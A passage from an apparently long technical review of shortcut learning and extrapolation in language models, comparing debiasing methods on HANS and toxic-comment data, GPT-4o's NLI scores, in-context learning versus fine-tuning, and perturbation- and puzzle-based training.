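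Besides possible exposure to the test sets, they mention that they studied only NLI and lacked the resources to test larger models. Many of the scores are also close to chance, where a residual may be mostly noise, and noise hides real correlations. The method tests only whether the moments when a model does unusually well on HANS are also the moments when it does unusually well on PAWS. A debiasing method could raise both scores even if these small fluctuations were unrelated.

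### From sentence pairs to toxic comments

*UNMASK* compares debiasing methods on two tasks. The researchers had a language model propose shortcuts as short programs that check a text for a surface pattern. They kept the patterns that were statistically tied to a label, then edited them out of examples to see whether a classifier's answers changed. Of ten patterns in MNLI, including three forms of word overlap, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The researchers then used the patterns to debias both models.

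The second task was to recognise toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. Comments that mention certain identities, such as Muslim or Black, are more often toxic in the training data, so a model can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. The researchers sorted the test comments into sixteen groups, by label and by which of eight identities they mention, and reported accuracy on the group where the model did worst. The table gives averages over three runs.

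| Method | BERT, HANS | BERT, comments | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 52.4% | 59.0% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 56.8% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 67.1% | 75.3% | 67.6% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 64.7% | 78.6% | 61.8% |

For every label, the balanced groups contain equal numbers of examples with and without each shortcut. SCER constrains the model's internal representation and emphasizes the group with the most errors. For both BERT and RoBERTa, the product of experts with group weights did best on HANS but worst of the four debiasing methods on comments. Several of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs for BERT, but the gaps on comments are clear for RoBERTa.

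The reversal is even sharper for a fifth method, which retrains only the output layer on the balanced groups. It gave the best results on comments, 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa, but on MNLI it lowered BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 62.1% to 37.9%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the NLI shortcuts are spread across all three labels in ways that a new output layer cannot correct, while the identity shortcut is tied mainly to the toxic label.

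Every method in the table beat standard fine-tuning on comments, so debiasing was useful on both tasks. But part of that gain may again come from shifting errors between groups. The product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by seven points, but its average over the sixteen groups was about 77.6%, almost the same as with standard fine-tuning, because other groups got worse. That may be worthwhile in practice if the aim is to treat comments about different people more equally, but it does not show that the model recognises toxicity better.

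The scores reported for each part of HANS imply that the product of experts raised BERT's d′ from about 0.9 to 1.2, whereas in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments it fell. RoBERTa's d′ barely changed, going from 2.2 to 2.1. BERT started from an unusually low score here, so it may have had more room to improve.

### Stronger pre-training on two kinds of bias

With standard fine-tuning, RoBERTa beat BERT by 22 points on HANS but trailed it by more than three points on the worst group of comments. RoBERTa's more extensive pre-training seems to have helped with word overlap but not with the link between identity and toxicity.

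One possible reason is that pre-training text contains plenty of evidence that word order affects meaning but may mention some groups mostly in hostile contexts. Pre-training could then make the correct feature easier to use in one task and the shortcut easier to use in the other. This would fit Lovering and colleagues' account, in which the outcome depends on how easily a model can extract each feature. But BERT and RoBERTa differ in several ways, and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

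### Taking a debiased model to another task

Applying a debiasing method again to a new task tests the method. To test more directly whether a model has learned a wider rule, researchers can debias it on one task and then use it on others without further training. *UNMASK* did this with its NLI models, using the probability of *entailment* to choose a label for film reviews (SST-2) and news articles (AG-News).

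The comparison included a method called Just Train Twice, which fine-tunes a model, finds the training examples it got wrong and trains again with more weight on those. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with standard fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model and method | HANS | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, product of experts | +11.4 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| BERT, product of experts with group weights | +12.6 | +0.2 | −5.8 |
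| BERT, Just Train Twice | +5.8 | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | +3.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts with group weights | +4.1 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| RoBERTa, Just Train Twice | −2.0 | +3.0 | +9.0 |

The largest gains on HANS brought no clear benefit on the other two tasks, and the only model that lost accuracy on HANS gained the most on both. The BERT results on news topics vary too much between runs to support a firm conclusion (the spread for Just Train Twice is almost 16 points), but RoBERTa's nine-point gain is several times the variation between its runs.

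This is a demanding and perhaps unfair test of transfer. Deciding whether a review is positive rarely depends on who did what to whom, so a model could learn the correct rule for HANS without the rule being useful there. Other NLI datasets are more similar to HANS. On SNLI, the product of experts barely changed BERT's accuracy (80.2% compared with 80.1%). SNLI does contain examples of complete overlap without entailment, but like MNLI it may have too few to affect the average. Although its cause is in doubt, the gain on WANLI in Rajaee and colleagues' tests is still the best sign that an improvement on HANS can come with one elsewhere.

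## Whether larger models and other ways of training change the answer

As recently as 2026, *UNMASK* tested debiasing only on BERT and RoBERTa. Current language models are many times larger, and people usually give them a task by describing it in a prompt, without fine-tuning.

Nobody appears to have published a HANS score for any of the leading models of 2026. The strongest model with a reported score seems to be GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

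### GPT-4o on HANS

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* asked GPT-4o whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. GPT-4o got 82% of the HANS examples right. That is somewhat better than Tu and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (77.1%) and McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers (76%), but well below the linguists (97%). Putting five labelled HANS examples in the prompt made no difference.

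The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4o on MNLI, so the score favours the pre-training view. But it is not evidence of extrapolation, because outsiders can't tell which patterns were absent from the model's training data. OpenAI has not published that data, which may include MNLI, HANS or similar exercises with their answers. GPT-4o's 91% on MNLI is even less informative, because a yes-or-no answer merges *neutral* with *contradiction*, which makes the task easier than the three-label version on which BERT scores 84%.

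Large fine-tuned models don't necessarily match GPT-4o's score. Boglioni and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged only 61.5% after training on 128 MNLI pairs. GPT-4o may have done better because it is a stronger model, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, or because nobody had fine-tuned it on a small dataset.

The researchers who tested GPT-4o also examined whether it helps to add an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence, a graph that records who did what to whom. For "The doctor visited the lawyer", the graph marks the doctor as the visitor and the lawyer as the person visited, which is the information needed to reject the reversed hypothesis.

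They first tried this by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI with the graphs written out as text. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from overall accuracy and the share of *entailment* answers.

| Input to BERT | MNLI | HANS | *Entailment* answers on HANS | HANS+ | HANS− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84% | 52% | 95% | 97% | 7% |
| Sentences and graphs | 83% | 47% | 13% | 10% | 84% |
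| Graphs | 74% | 51% | 98% | 99% | 3% |

When BERT was given both sentences and graphs, its accuracy on HANS− rose from 7% to 84%, but only because it switched from accepting nearly every pair to rejecting nearly every pair. This is the clearest case yet of the pattern the sceptical view describes, although the researchers were not trying to debias the model. With graphs alone, BERT again accepted nearly every pair. The graphs stated who did what to whom, but the MNLI labels gave BERT little reason to use that information.

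Adding the graphs raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered it on MNLI from 91% to 75%. GPT-4o answered "No" more often on both. The researchers conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences and don't help the model reason about meaning. For example, "Everything you're looking for is available" and "everything can be found" have similar meanings but quite different graphs.

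By their counts, GPT-4o gave 1,759 more "No" answers on HANS and about 1,500 more correct answers overall. Accuracy on HANS− must therefore have risen by about 11 points, while accuracy on HANS+ fell by only about one. On MNLI, errors made up more than four-fifths of the net increase in "No" answers.

The gain on HANS could come from a change of threshold rather than better judgement. For example, GPT-4o could have gone from 99% on HANS+ and 65% on HANS− to about 98% and 76%, with almost the same d′. These figures are hypothetical, because the researchers don't report the two halves separately.

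### Sentences with missing words

A different kind of test removes information that a model should need. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes all the nouns or all the verbs from NLI pairs. Without nouns, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" both become "The visited the". The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

R = (a′ − c) / (a − c),

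where a is accuracy on the original pairs, a′ is accuracy on the damaged pairs and c is chance. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on undamaged MNLI pairs, had an R of 72% without nouns, which means that it still labelled about 73% of the damaged pairs correctly.

The table compares it with three large models that received the task in a prompt. RTE is an older entailment dataset, and ANLI consists of examples chosen because earlier models got them wrong. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs, then R without nouns.

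| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8%, 72% | 70.8%, 19% | 56.1%, 24% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5%, 56% | 80.1%, 48% | 71.4%, 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2%, 49% | 88.5%, 37% | 57.7%, 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7%, 36% | 85.6%, 17% | 63.6%, 23% |

On MNLI, the large models depended more on the nouns than RoBERTa did, perhaps because RoBERTa had learned cues peculiar to MNLI, such as negation, that remain when the nouns are deleted. But the large models still kept between a third and just over half of their above-chance accuracy, and on RTE two of them kept more than RoBERTa did. The large models may have used cues in the remaining words or remembered the original pairs from pre-training.

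Without nouns, GPT-4o's answers also became more uniform, with its most frequent answer rising from 38% to 65% of MNLI pairs. Correcting for this preference reduced the drop in accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the model favoring one answer more heavily. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore misjudge a large model for the same reason it can misjudge BERT.

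Word overlap also seems to matter in harder NLI tasks. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models tend to do worse on inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences have fewer words in common. It measures overlap by Levenshtein distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, which also tends to grow with sentence length. Accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, so the correlation is weak evidence that overlap itself affects accuracy.

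None of these tests controls what the models learned from, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. Experiments that control the examples in the prompt come closer to testing it.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

In *in-context learning*, a model can learn a task from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two rules always agreed. The labels were "0" and "1", which gave no hint about the task. In a natural language inference prompt, for instance, 1 might go with pairs that have both entailment and complete overlap, and 0 with pairs that have neither. The study then tested the models on 1,200 examples where the rules disagreed.

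This is a clean test of which rule a model extends, at least with respect to the prompt. Only the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained on many tasks phrased as requests, tended to follow entailment on NLI. The researchers point out that this training may have included similar tasks, in which case the labelled evidence was missing only from the prompt. The two versions also differed in their pre-training data.

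The researchers then tried to steer the models toward the intended rule. The table shows how often each model followed that rule, averaged over NLI, question answering and toxic comment detection.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| With meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| With an instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| With an explanation of each label | 53.9% | 66.0% |
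| With some counterexamples | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Counterexamples helped both models, as the coverage view predicts. But an instruction helped the instruction-tuned model slightly more than counterexamples did, even though the examples remained ambiguous. Thus a model that understands instructions can be told what BERT could learn only from labels. An instruction barely helped the original GPT-3, so pre-training on a huge amount of text was not enough to make instructions effective.

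A strong preference can also override labelled evidence. When the researchers wanted the instruction-tuned model to sort reviews by a shallow feature such as punctuation, it kept sorting them by sentiment despite both instructions and counterexamples. This result strongly supports the pre-training view, if that view is broadened to include everything a model learned before it saw the prompt. It also shows that a preference for the more meaningful rule is unhelpful when the user wants a different one.

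### The same information in a prompt or in the weights

If in-context learning and fine-tuning lead to different rules, BERT's failures may be due more to fine-tuning than to language models in general. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by either fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or putting the same documents in its prompt.

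They mostly used made-up facts, so that the model couldn't know the answers already. The main tests were these:

| Training material | Withheld from training |
|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities, some always named before their description | Naming those celebrities from their descriptions |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The reverse, "glon are less dangerous than femp" |
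| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion, "All troff are yomp" |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with invented names | Reversals, deductions, and facts about categories mentioned only once |

The difference was largest for the celebrities. Accuracy was close to 100% with the documents in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning, although guessing among the four names on offer would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always chose a name that it had seen after a description in training, whatever the description. Those names belonged to another group of celebrities, who appeared in both orders during training. BERT's accuracy on HANS− also falls far below chance because of a shortcut.

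In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on the comparisons, though by a smaller margin, and much better on the syllogisms. The fine-tuned model did draw some correct conclusions from syllogisms, but Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple associations can produce these. A model that has learned to connect X with Y and Y with Z may then connect X with Z, which is correct for some syllogisms but not for most.

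On the largest datasets, the prompt held only about an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts confused the model, so the amount of material did not favour in-context learning. But the comparison used only one model, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that invented words may affect the results. They also note that Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) had argued that fine-tuning and in-context learning are more alike than they might seem.

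For standard fine-tuning, these results extend the coverage view to a much larger model than BERT and to a task other than classification. The model could reverse a statement given in its prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning was not due to a general inability to do so. The models in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments likewise did not always use linguistic features that they could represent.

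In an apparent exception, fine-tuning on the articles about invented categories gave above-chance accuracy on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think that other facts in the articles made this possible. If the articles say that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to conclude that eagles are birds. The training data lacked the exact statement but contained related evidence, much as MNLI still contains partial-overlap pairs after the complete-overlap ones are deleted. For categories with only one fact in the articles, in-context learning was hardly better than fine-tuning.

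The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a language model write out what follows from the training documents and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then matched or beat in-context learning on many of the tests.

This improvement is not clear evidence of extrapolation, because the added text probably contained many of the tested reversals. One of the prompts used to generate it included a worked example of a reversal, from "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". Fine-tuning still needed examples of the missing pattern, and the improvement came from using the model's in-context abilities to generate them. For NLI, the equivalent would be to have a capable model write the missing counterexamples before fine-tuning a smaller one.

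### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the training signal. The model produces an answer and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

J = E[r(x, y)],

where x is a training prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward. Suppose that two rules give the same answer to every training prompt. They then earn the same expected reward, so J doesn't favour either of them. The model produces its own answers, but it doesn't produce new prompts on which the rules would differ.

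Replacing labels with rewards therefore does not fill a gap in the training data. This fits Cruz and colleagues' finding that GPT-2, trained by reinforcement learning without counterexamples, did better when the correct feature was easier to extract. Rewards could still change the outcome if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because it might then sometimes compare who visited whom and at other times just check for shared words. Both methods would earn the same reward on unambiguous pairs, so the model's habits before training would strongly influence which one it ended up using, much as the pre-training view holds.

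To compare the two kinds of training fairly, researchers would have to start from the same model, train on the same MNLI pairs with the complete-overlap counterexamples removed, and report results on both halves of HANS. A comparison on new kinds of problem would not answer the question unless researchers also showed that the training data did not determine which rule was correct.

### Training on altered text

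Two papers from May 2026 try to improve extrapolation by altering the text that a model reads. In the first, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) insert synonyms of randomly chosen words at random places in a text before the model predicts the next word. They do this both in training and when the trained model is in use.

They also give a mathematical definition of extrapolation. Take all the models of a certain kind that make identical predictions on every training text, and consider a new text x′ at a distance of at most δ from the training texts. The *extrapolation uncertainty* is the largest disagreement that can arise:

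U(δ) = max TV(P(· | x′), P′(· | x′)),

where the maximum covers all such texts and all pairs of such models, P and P′. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. A class of models extrapolates perfectly if U(δ) is 0 at every distance.

This describes the difficulty with MNLI well. Without the counterexamples, a model that follows the overlap rule and one that follows the correct rule can agree on every training pair and disagree completely on the doctor and lawyer example, so the uncertainty is 1.

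But low uncertainty only means that the models agree, and they could all be wrong. If every model of that kind followed the overlap rule, the uncertainty would be 0, yet all would fail on HANS−. The strongest theorem in the paper has the same problem. It guarantees perfect extrapolation if the alteration treats each new text exactly like some training text. An alteration that shuffled all the words would treat "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" alike, so a model could not distinguish them.

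The guarantees also need strong alterations. Cen, Zhu and colleagues show that when the alteration replaces each word at random with probability β, the uncertainty is at most 2(1 − β)δ, where δ is the distance in words. Since the uncertainty can never exceed 1, this bound is informative for a text one word away only if β is above 0.5. The experiments on real text used an alteration strength of 0.025. They inserted synonyms, so the bound does not apply to them directly, but the comparison gives an idea of the gap between theory and practice.

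The researchers trained three models on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, then had them continue other kinds of text. They measured similarity to human writing with Mauve, a score on which higher is better. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised GPT-2's score from 0.47 to 0.57 on web pages and from 0.10 to 0.17 on stories. Altering the text only during training or only during use brought no significant gain.

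Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for this method in the second paper, *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*. They tested it on three models, and in every comparison but one, models trained with it predicted text worse than models trained the ordinary way, as measured by perplexity. This was not an exact repeat, because they used a weaker alteration and left out the unaltered text. Their own method replaces the inserted synonyms with small changes to the model's internal representation of each word, and trains a second network to choose those changes.

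Their own method did much better. For GPT-Neo, perplexity fell from 110 to 66 on web pages, from 55 to 28 on computer code and from 189 to 127 on German text. However, the baselines adjusted all the weights, while their method froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones at a learning rate 40 to 100 times lower. Ordinary training on English Wikipedia may have made the models worse at code and German, and the new method may just have preserved more of their original ability. A simpler method, which adds random noise to the representations but trains all the weights at the baseline rate, came close on GPT-Neo, with perplexities of 68, 26 and 131. Noise therefore seems to help somewhat, but there is little sign that learning the noise matters for GPT-Neo.

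Cen, Gu and colleagues also list two Wikipedia collections as separate tests, but each combination of model and method has the same score on both, so they count as one test.

In both papers, text counts as unfamiliar if it differs from the small collection used for training, but the models had almost certainly seen web pages, and some of them code, in pre-training. Better predictions on such text are useful and mildly support the hopeful view that a change in training can help, but they don't show that a model has learned a rule its labelled data did not determine. A test on HANS would be especially interesting because inserting words at random could make a model less sensitive to word order, which HANS depends on.

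### Training on abstract reasoning

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on puzzles made of symbols and numbers, then tested them on problems in ordinary language. The three kinds of puzzle were deduction (finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula), induction (continuing a number sequence) and abduction (working back from a conclusion to the facts that would make it true).

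The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on solutions that two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote for about 16,500 puzzles. They call a test out-of-domain if it uses a kind of puzzle missing from training, or ordinary language and knowledge of the world. The second group includes detective stories, claims from Twitter and Wikipedia, and logic problems in English.

Training on deduction gave the best average on the ordinary-language tests, 58.7% for Llama and 70.1% for Qwen, and gains reached 14.6 points. But the kind of puzzle made little difference. For Qwen, the best averages from training on deduction, induction, abduction or all three were within about one point of each other.

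The models probably did not improve by learning sound logic from the puzzles. The best averages came from training on solutions by Llama-3.3-70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles when the researchers tested it. They did not remove solutions with wrong answers, so if Llama did about as well on the training puzzles, roughly two-thirds of those solutions were wrong. Training on Llama's solutions also lowered Qwen's accuracy on the symbolic puzzles in 43 of 48 comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the smaller models learned to work step by step and applied this to knowledge they already had.

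If that explanation is right, the result favours the pre-training view, in which fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities. It would also resemble the more optimistic account of debiasing, in which a second round of training changes how BERT uses what it has already learned. But both student models had already been trained extensively on instructions, and that training may well have included logic problems in English. Nobody has shown that the test patterns, which were absent from the puzzles, were also absent from the models' earlier training data.
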